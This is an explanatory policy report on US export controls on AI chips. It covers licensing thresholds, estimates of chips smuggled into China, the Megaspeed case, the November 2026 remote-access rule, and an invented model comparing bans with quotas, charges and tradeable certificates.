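# Quotas, charges and tradeable certificates for AI chips as alternatives to export controls

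## What do export controls on AI chips control, and what else could a government use?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models. An export control is a rule that forbids shipping a product to certain places or buyers, or for certain uses, without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied export controls to the most powerful AI chips, mainly to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get. Licensing is only one way to do this. A government could also cap the quantity of chips exported, charge a fee on each sale, issue certificates that firms can trade, require sellers to serve domestic buyers first, or let foreigners rent computing power without owning the hardware.

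### Chips and compute

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images, which takes many small calculations at once. AI models mostly multiply matrices and vectors, which can also be split into many small calculations, so GPUs do this work more efficiently than general-purpose processors, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). They also found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work, has doubled about every 1.43 years.

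People in the field measure computing power, or "compute", either as a stock of chips weighted by performance or as the number of calculations done. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Large AI projects are also hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity. And chips have published speeds, so a regulator can add up their total computing power.

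The research group Epoch AI counts chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's highest rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. The unit is crude, since a chip's usefulness also depends on the job it does. The counts are also uncertain because most companies do not publish chip sales. For Nvidia and its rival AMD, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from reported revenue. A government that could demand sales records would get a more accurate count.

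### From design to data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon account for most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. Google's chip, the TPU, is catching up in volume. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. That equals a tenth of the world's total AI compute in May 2026. China has its own chip designers, including Huawei and Cambricon.

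Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, and the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). In the same ranking, Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, had 5.4%, according to 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. These shares cover all kinds of chips, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production, which needs its most advanced production lines. TSMC depends on ASML of the Netherlands, the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

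AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. One stack of the newest standard moves about 40 times as much data per second as an ordinary memory module, according to calculations in Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Michael Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post about TSMC's possible entry into memory, describes a shortage so severe that Nvidia has been looking for new suppliers.

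Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks on a slab of silicon, with wiring too fine for any circuit board. TSMC also does much of this work, and specialists such as Amkor do some. Server makers then mount the packages on boards and the boards in racks. This step is the least concentrated. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron of Taiwan compete with Dell and Supermicro, and resellers handle many of the finished machines.

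The chain ends with the data centres. Epoch AI found that five American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google and Amazon are also the main AI chip designers after Nvidia, so the same company can sell, buy and rent out compute.

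### How a US licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. Its control list assigns a code to each restricted product. AI chips fall under 3A090, and servers and other computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Most of the chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States, so BIS also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, under the foreign direct product rule.

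Whether a chip is on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

BIS uses a chip's highest TPP at any bit length. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The main entry on the list starts at a TPP of 4,800. Lower thresholds apply to chips with high performance for their area, because otherwise a designer could avoid the limit by selling several small chips instead of a big one.

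An exporter must apply for a licence to sell a chip on the list, and the outcome depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without presuming a refusal. In January 2026 BIS moved some sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of around 36,000, stays under the presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, since few exporters apply when they expect a refusal.

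These lines determine how far behind a restricted buyer falls. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the best controlled chips with the best that such a buyer could get. They estimate that the recent loosening of the controls could shrink the performance gap from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

Some licence requirements depend on where the buyer is headquartered rather than where the chip is going. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (BIS calls these countries "Country Group D:5"). The requirement therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS introduced it in November 2023. Exporters later asked whether it still applied, and BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced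 Computing Items* (2026) that it did.

All of these controls apply to the movement of chips. Renting time on chips in someone else's data centre, known as remote access, does not move any. BIS did not add a licence requirement for data centres that sell such access on a large scale until November 2026.

The main steps so far:

- 7 October 2022: BIS introduces controls on advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.
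- 25 October 2023: BIS publishes a revised version in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- 17 November 2023: The headquarters requirement begins.
- 2 December 2024: BIS widens its reach over foreign-made products in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, under the title *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.
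- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security adds due-diligence procedures for foundries and packaging firms.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 30 September 2025: BIS extends its controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.
- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year.
- 15 January 2026: Case-by-case review begins for H200-class chips bound for China and Macau.
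- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms the headquarters requirement.
- 9 November 2026: BIS prolongs the suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
- 15 November 2026: BIS announces its remote-access rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: That rule takes effect and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

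### The other instruments

A quota, or cap, limits the quantity of chips or compute that firms may make, sell, export or use. A quota counted in chips would let through more compute every year, because newer chips are faster. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, by You's estimate, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% in number but doubled in compute for this reason. A quota counted in TPP would keep the limit on compute fixed while the market grew. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that pace, a fixed TPP quota would fall to about a sixth of its original share of new sales within two years. Quotas also create scarcity rent, the extra money that a capped product earns because buyers will pay more than it costs to supply. Suppose a chip normally sells for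 $30,000 and a quota leaves so few that buyers bid $45,000. The design of the quota determines who gets the extra $15,000.

With a charge, the government sets a price and lets the market determine the quantity. The charge can be a tax, a tariff, a flat fee per chip or a share of the seller's revenue. It deters the buyers who value chips least and raises public money from the rest. Its weakness for security purposes is that a buyer who is rich or backed by a state can pay the charge and still get the chips. A government that wants to keep a rival's compute below a particular level cannot know in advance what charge would achieve that.

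Tradeable certificates combine a cap with a market. If a government capped next year's exports at 1 million H100-equivalents, it would auction or give away a million certificates, and exporters would hand one in for each H100-equivalent they shipped. Firms with spare certificates could sell them to firms that needed more, so the right to export would go to whoever would pay the most for it. Emissions trading works this way with tonnes of carbon dioxide. Certificates could also cover making, owning or using chips. An owner would need to hold an ownership certificate for as long as it kept the chip.

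A domestic priority rule gives buyers in the supplying country first claim on chips and leaves the rest for foreign buyers, without setting a numerical limit on exports. The rule has no effect when chips are plentiful. But demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so a strict rule could hold back a lot of exports.

Finally, a government could allow firms to rent out compute where it forbids them to sell chips. The chips stay in a data centre that the supplier controls, and the foreign customer buys hours on them over a network. The supplier can meter the use, check who the customer is and cut off access, which it could not do after exporting the chips. This is the same remote access that worries BIS, and whether it is a policy instrument or a loophole depends on whether anyone supervises the supplier.

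In law these instruments overlap with export controls, because a licence can carry conditions. The January 2026 policy contains a quota and a priority rule. An exporter of H200s must certify that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of those to American customers, and will not delay any American order. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes a quota in the AI Diffusion Rule, which for some destinations let sellers ship up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to any one buyer. That is about 1,700 H200s. Licences have also involved charges. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences.

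### Enforcement, leakage and market power

Any of these instruments can look good on paper, so it helps to put the same questions to each.

How hard a rule is to enforce depends on what officials have to observe. They need to see only one invoice at the time of sale to collect a charge, but to police a cap on ownership or use, they need to know where the chips are years later, and perhaps how they are being used. Sastry and colleagues include an international registry of AI chips among the tools that governments might build for this.

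Leakage is compute that reaches restricted buyers despite the limit. It can happen through diversion, remote access, or supply that the limit does not cover, such as chips that Huawei designs and SMIC fabricates. In diversion, someone buys a chip legally and passes it to a forbidden buyer or place, often by smuggling. The three routes are partial substitutes, so a government that closes one should expect buyers to offer more for the other two.

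Market power is the ability of a seller, a buyer or a certificate holder to move the price by changing how much it trades. The chip industry already has a lot of it, because one designer and one foundry dominate and five companies own most of the compute. A cap can add to it. For example, if certificates were tradeable, a hyperscaler could buy a large block of them and leave them unused, which would leave its competitors short of chips.

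## How much computing power gets past export controls?

Researchers use indictments, press reports, online listings and customs records to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China, because nobody has a direct count. The most detailed estimate is about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute. The true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which the smuggling estimates exclude.

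### Estimates from known cases

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. This was probably too low. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) is the source of the often-repeated figure of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

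That figure is the median result of a simulation of two smuggling methods. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and ship them to China. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, order chips in bulk from server makers and send part of the order to China. CNAS took plausible ranges for the number of such companies and the size of their orders, mostly from press reports, and sampled from those ranges many times. The results ran from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered these claims unreliable.

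The figure of 660,000 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the quantity separately at each end. At the supply end, it added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The detection rate is largely a guess. Epoch AI used a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

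At the buyers' end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass vendors, which gave 700,000. Combining the two simulations gives 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two cases, one involving the American server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged total at the supply end, so the estimate depends heavily on them. US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which sent most of them to China through brokers. But in the indictment, they value the servers that reached China at only $510 million.

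The published estimates also share some of their inputs. Epoch AI took its number of vendors for 2024 from CNAS. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected the CNAS figure forward to get 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence for them than it would be if they were independent.

### Estimates from trade records

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. If the chips were all B200s, in servers that draw about 14 kilowatts, there would be around 860,000 of them, with the computing power of nearly 2 million H100s. Allowing for the power used in cooling would lower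 both numbers. Either way, the total is well above Epoch AI's median, though it also covers most of another year.

In public customs data, China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This gap is poor evidence of smuggling by itself. Such records never match exactly, because China records where a machine was made and Taiwan records where it is going. If a Taiwanese factory ships a server to Malaysia and the buyer moves it to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia, while China counts an import from Taiwan. This happens with legal goods too, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that nobody needs a licence to sell to China.

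The prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments by the number of units and got $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. The average rose steeply in 2026. Some of these machines could contain H200s that BIS had licensed for China, but a licensed exporter would have little reason to send them through Malaysia.

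They count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If the chips are sold in eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, that buys 220,000 chips, which would draw about 0.4 gigawatts. The public records for 2026 therefore account for perhaps a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of that figure must be based on earlier years, other routes or SemiAnalysis's private data, which outsiders cannot check. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

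| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Simulation of shell companies and cloud fronts |
| Zakaria, ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS figure projected forward |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Alleged diversion and Chinese resale market |
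| Nanos and colleagues | Through late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given | Supply-chain data and trade records |

### Megaspeed and the Senate testimony

Megaspeed resembles the cloud fronts in the CNAS model, although no court has found that it was one. The company started in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

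Epoch AI based its figure for Megaspeed on a gap in the inventory. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000, mostly from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. They might be in China, in a warehouse, or with a buyer somewhere else, so Epoch AI included zero in its range for the number diverted.

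The investigation into Megaspeed has been slow. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), US authorities opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site. The US Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department publicly described the case on 17 November 2026. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the investigation is criminal.

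On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List, its blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American technology (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware).

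There is now physical evidence as well. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced the serial numbers of servers reportedly found in Shanghai to its own shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Unlike an inventory gap, a serial number links a specific machine to a specific sale. Gigabyte shipped those servers months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, so dropping that customer did not close the Malaysian route.

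Nvidia had long denied that anyone was diverting its most advanced chips to China, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. He also testified that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The reported testimony does not include a figure for the amount smuggled, so it does not help in choosing between the estimates, but it makes it hard to keep arguing that diversion is negligible or invented.

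*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the export controls but could not control how its chips move through the supply chain. If Nvidia did comply, the controls have a weakness, because a seller can follow the rules and still supply smugglers.

### How remote access works

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained about more than smuggling. In Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott also cites reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A typical arrangement has four steps:

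1. A cloud company with headquarters outside China buys Nvidia servers. Before November 2026 it needed no US licence to do this in Malaysia.
2. It installs them in its own building or in rented space. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, leased 18 megawatts from the data centre operator DayOne, enough for about 14,000 H100s.
3. A Chinese AI company rents the servers and sends its code and training data over the network.
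4. The servers train the model, and the customer downloads it. A trained model is a file, so the customer can then run it anywhere.

Many of the small Southeast Asian cloud companies known as "neoclouds" sell this service to Chinese clients, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). In April 2026 Epoch AI described it as generally legal, provided the supplier screened customers against sanctions lists and respected end-use limits. BIS took a stricter view of some past arrangements in its November rule, but Morrison Foerster considers that view open to challenge.

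A Chinese developer can almost completely replace smuggled chips with rented computing power. The main drawbacks are that the supplier may cut off access and that the developer's data is stored on someone else's machines. None of the estimates above covers rented computing power, so even a perfect count of smuggled chips would understate how much gets past the controls.

### The November 2026 rule

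The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to remote access in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the BIS announcement. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that this was a first.

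An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule uses the same headquarters test as the existing controls to determine which companies count as Chinese. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, as Morrison Foerster explains. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let some buyers import in a year.

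The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work and data as one system. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H200s at each of ten unlinked sites. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly during training. It would work much better for running a finished model, since a small group of chips can answer each query.

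If a data centre takes on enough Chinese customers to pass the threshold after buying its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if the chips were second-hand. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban remote access outright. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network. The same GPUs can train a language model, so someone will have to check what the customer is using them for.

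The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it has threatened import restrictions on any country that tolerates evasion.

Exporters, foundries and data centres must investigate their customers, including for indirect Chinese ownership. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot safely ignore warning signs. Some shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

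By 13 November, before the rule came out, banks had paused about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia, according to banking executives cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Nanos and colleagues write that Nvidia has since reportedly told the firms that build its servers to stop supplying the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told buyers in those countries that their existing orders will not arrive. Malaysiakini reports that DayOne is ending its contract with Speedmatrix.

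So large companies are taking the rule seriously, and some legitimate buyers are presumably losing their orders too. It is too early to know whether Chinese developers have less compute as a result. Under the rule, Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.

### Who enforces the controls?

BIS enforces the controls on a small budget. CNAS put its total budget at $191 million in 2025 and its annual spending on export enforcement at about $55 million. If each employee costs $200,000 a year in pay, benefits and travel, $55 million supports about 275 people to cover every product on the control list, of which AI chips are a small part. The $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026 is 200 times the enforcement budget. CNAS also estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three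 reported cases.

The White House asked Congress to give BIS $313 million for fiscal year 2026, a 64% increase. CNAS supported this and suggested cheaper measures. BIS could require a notice whenever a controlled chip changes owners, and Congress could pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties. Chips could also report their location.

A bigger budget would not fix every delay. Seventeen months passed between Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed and the Entity List decision, much longer than a smuggler needs to set up a new shell company. Part of that time may have been needed for a criminal case.

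### Do the controls still limit China?

One argument that the controls still limit China is that its total compute remains small. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, including the smuggled chips. Five American hyperscalers had 71%. All the compute smuggled through 2025 was about as much as one American AI company, xAI, had at the time. Chips can also resell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if the chips were easy to get.

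The case that the controls fail rests on the share of China's AI compute that is smuggled, the growth in smuggling, and the chips Chinese developers use. At the top of Epoch AI's range, most of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 was smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and the SemiAnalysis figure suggests that smuggling continued in 2026. CNAS counted 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025 for which the hardware was known, and only two used Chinese chips. This shows that Chinese developers found enough foreign chips, some of them legal, to build competitive models, and that they would lose a lot if the supply stopped.

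These figures are consistent, because a flow of chips can be large for China and still small beside what American companies buy. The disagreement is about how much China would have bought without controls, which nobody can observe. Sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits, give some idea. Chinese companies bought nearly $18 billion worth between its launch in 2024 and the American restrictions of April 2025, according to Epoch AI. They would surely have spent more on better chips.

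The H20's price also helps to explain why smuggling is profitable. That $18 billion bought about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $80,000 each. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler could charge double and still offer far cheaper compute than the legal product. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the H20, which has fast memory and is better at running models than its speed suggests. When the United States restricted the H20 as well, more than $1 billion of chips were smuggled between April and July 2025, according to the Financial Times.

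Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. How long the delay lasts depends partly on how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Data on these rentals may improve. If data centres comply with the February 2027 deadline, their licence applications will give BIS a list of the foreign sites that serve Chinese customers on a large scale.

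## What changes when a ban becomes a quota, a charge or a tradeable certificate?

Smuggling AI chips into China is profitable because they sell there for well above the manufacturer's price. The larger this gap, the more smuggling is worth doing, and replacing a ban with another instrument changes the gap. A quota, a charge and tradeable certificates that lead to the same number of legal exports all leave the same gap, and therefore the same amount of smuggling. They differ in who gets the price gap on legal exports and in what happens when the government misjudges the market.

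### An invented example

Suppose foreign buyers would pay P = 100 − Q for the last of Q chips, with prices in thousands of dollars and quantities in thousands of chips. At home, anyone can buy any number of chips for 30 each. Smuggling gets harder as it grows, because smugglers need more shell companies and riskier routes. The last of s smuggled chips costs them 2s on top of the purchase price. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the power of a monopoly seller or a dominant certificate holder to set the price.

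With no limits, exports grow until the foreign price falls to 30, which happens at 70 chips.

Under a ban, smugglers are the only suppliers. They keep going until the foreign price only just covers the cost of the last chip:

100 − s = 30 + 2s, so s = 23.3

The foreign price is then 76.7. Many chips get past the ban, but foreign buyers still get only a third of what they would have bought without it.

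A quota of 20 adds 20 legal chips to whatever smugglers bring in:

100 − (20 + s) = 30 + 2s, so s = 16.7

Foreign buyers now get 36.7 chips at a price of 63.3. Allowing 20 legal exports has added only 13.3 to the total, because the legal chips replaced 6.7 smuggled ones. An exporter with the right to ship a chip can buy it for 30 and sell it for 63.3, so the right is worth 33.3, which is also its market price if the government issues these rights as tradeable certificates.

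Now suppose the government replaces the quota with a charge of 33.3 on each exported chip. A legal chip then costs a foreign buyer 63.3, and nobody will pay a smuggler more than that. Smugglers therefore stop where 30 + 2s = 63.3, which is 16.7 chips. At that price foreign buyers want 36.7 chips in total, so legal exporters sell them the other 20, and every number is the same as under the quota.

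A charge of 25% of the home price, or 7.5, gives a foreign price of 37.5. Smuggling falls to 3.75 chips, but foreign buyers get 62.5 chips.

| Policy | Legal exports | Smuggled | Total | Foreign price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 70 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Ban | 0 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 76.7 |
| Quota or certificates for 20 | 20 | 16.7 | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| Charge of 33.3 | 20 | 16.7 | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| Charge of 7.5 (25%) | 58.75 | 3.75 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

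In every row, the number of smuggled chips is half the gap between the foreign and home prices. Smugglers respond to the gap in the same way whether a tax or a shortage created it.

The choice of instrument affects who gets the scarcity rent of $667 million (20 × 33.3). The government gets it under a charge or a certificate auction, and exporters get it if officials give them certificates for free. If officials give import rights to foreign buyers and home sellers compete for the orders, the rent goes to the buyers the government wants to restrict. Smugglers make $544 million under the ban, $278 million under the quota and $14 million under the 25% charge.

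A government that likes the revenue may also want a lower charge than its security officials do. In the example, revenue is highest at a charge of 23.3, when foreign buyers get 46.7 chips. A charge of 46.7 or more stops all legal exports, as a ban would.

### Do charges reduce smuggling?

Some argue that governments should prefer price instruments for chips because they reduce the rent that attracts smugglers. On this view, replacing the ban on H200-class sales to China with a cap and a charge was right, but the 25% charge the White House announced barely reduces the incentive to smuggle, because Chinese buyers would pay several times the normal price.

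Smuggling does rise with the price gap, but a charge reduces it no more than a quota that lets through the same number of chips. The 25% charge in the example cuts smuggling by 84% compared with the ban, because nearly everyone who wants a chip can buy one legally. A quota of 58.75 would cut it by the same amount. The drawback of both is that foreign buyers get almost as many chips as they would with no limits.

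Whether a 25% charge is too low depends on the quota. If the charge is the only limit, it removes most of the incentive to smuggle, however much buyers would have paid under a ban. But if the government combines the 7.5 charge with a quota of 20, chips are as scarce as under the quota alone, so the foreign price stays at 63.3 and smuggling at 16.7. The charge just moves 7.5 of the 33.3 rent on each chip from whoever holds the export rights to the government. Raising the charge would not reduce smuggling. Up to 33.3, a higher charge only moves more of the rent, and beyond that it cuts legal exports below the quota and increases smuggling.

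Bhagwati (1978), in *Illegal Transactions and Exchange Control*, also concluded that tariffs and quotas both make smuggling profitable, for exports as well as imports. Quotas tended to produce more smuggling in the developing countries he examined, but only because they created larger price gaps. Governments there rarely set tariffs above 100%, whereas quotas quite often had the effect of a tariff that high. The quota of 20 in the example is equivalent to a charge of 111%, and few politicians would announce a charge that high. So charges might well reduce smuggling in practice, because governments set them too low to restrict trade much.

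Traders can also evade a percentage charge without smuggling, by understating the price. Bhagwati describes a comparison of American and Philippine records for 62 goods, in which importers understated values more when the tariff was higher. In Turkey, false invoices were common for machinery, which often had no standard price for customs officers to check the invoices against. The same could happen with AI servers, since sellers configure them differently for each customer. A flat fee per chip or per unit of TPP would avoid the problem.

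More recent evidence seems to favour charges over bans. *Illegal trade in natural resources* (Vézina, 2014) compares the exports recorded by 43 countries, mostly of minerals, metals and wood, with the imports their trading partners recorded. The gap between the two records was up to 87% larger for products with an export tax and about 12 times larger for products with an export ban. The gap was also more closely linked to export barriers in corrupt countries, which suggests that much of it was smuggling.

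The figure for bans may be unreliable because only about 40 of the 22,452 observations involved one. The measure also compares imports with recorded exports, which should be close to zero under a ban, so the ratio can rise much more than smuggling does. In the example, smuggling is only 40% higher under the ban than under the quota, but the ratio goes from 1.8 to infinity.

Vézina found no significant effect for export licences. Licences may be harder to evade, or the cheating may happen earlier, when traders bribe officials or lie to get a licence, which would not show up in trade records. The second explanation is more worrying for AI chips, because a shell company with good paperwork can look like a legitimate buyer.

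### When the government misjudges the market

The quota and the charge in the example match only because the government knows the demand curve. Suppose demand turns out 20 higher, so that P = 120 − Q. Under the quota, the foreign price rises and smugglers respond:

120 − (20 + s) = 30 + 2s, so s = 23.3

Under the quota, the total rises from 36.7 to 43.3 chips, and all the extra chips are smuggled. Under the charge, the foreign price stays at 63.3. Buyers take 56.7 chips, and all the extra ones are legal. The quota keeps the total lower but leads to more smuggling.

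The result is different if the surprise is about smuggling. Suppose smugglers find an easier route and their last chip costs only s extra instead of 2s. Under the quota, smuggling rises to 25 and the total to 45. Under the charge, smugglers undercut legal exporters and smuggling rises to 33.3, but the price is still 63.3, so the total is still 36.7. Legal exports fall to 3.3, and the government's revenue falls from $667 million to $111 million.

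| Surprise | Quota of 20: smuggled | Quota of 20: total | Charge of 33.3: smuggled | Charge of 33.3: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Demand rises by 20 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
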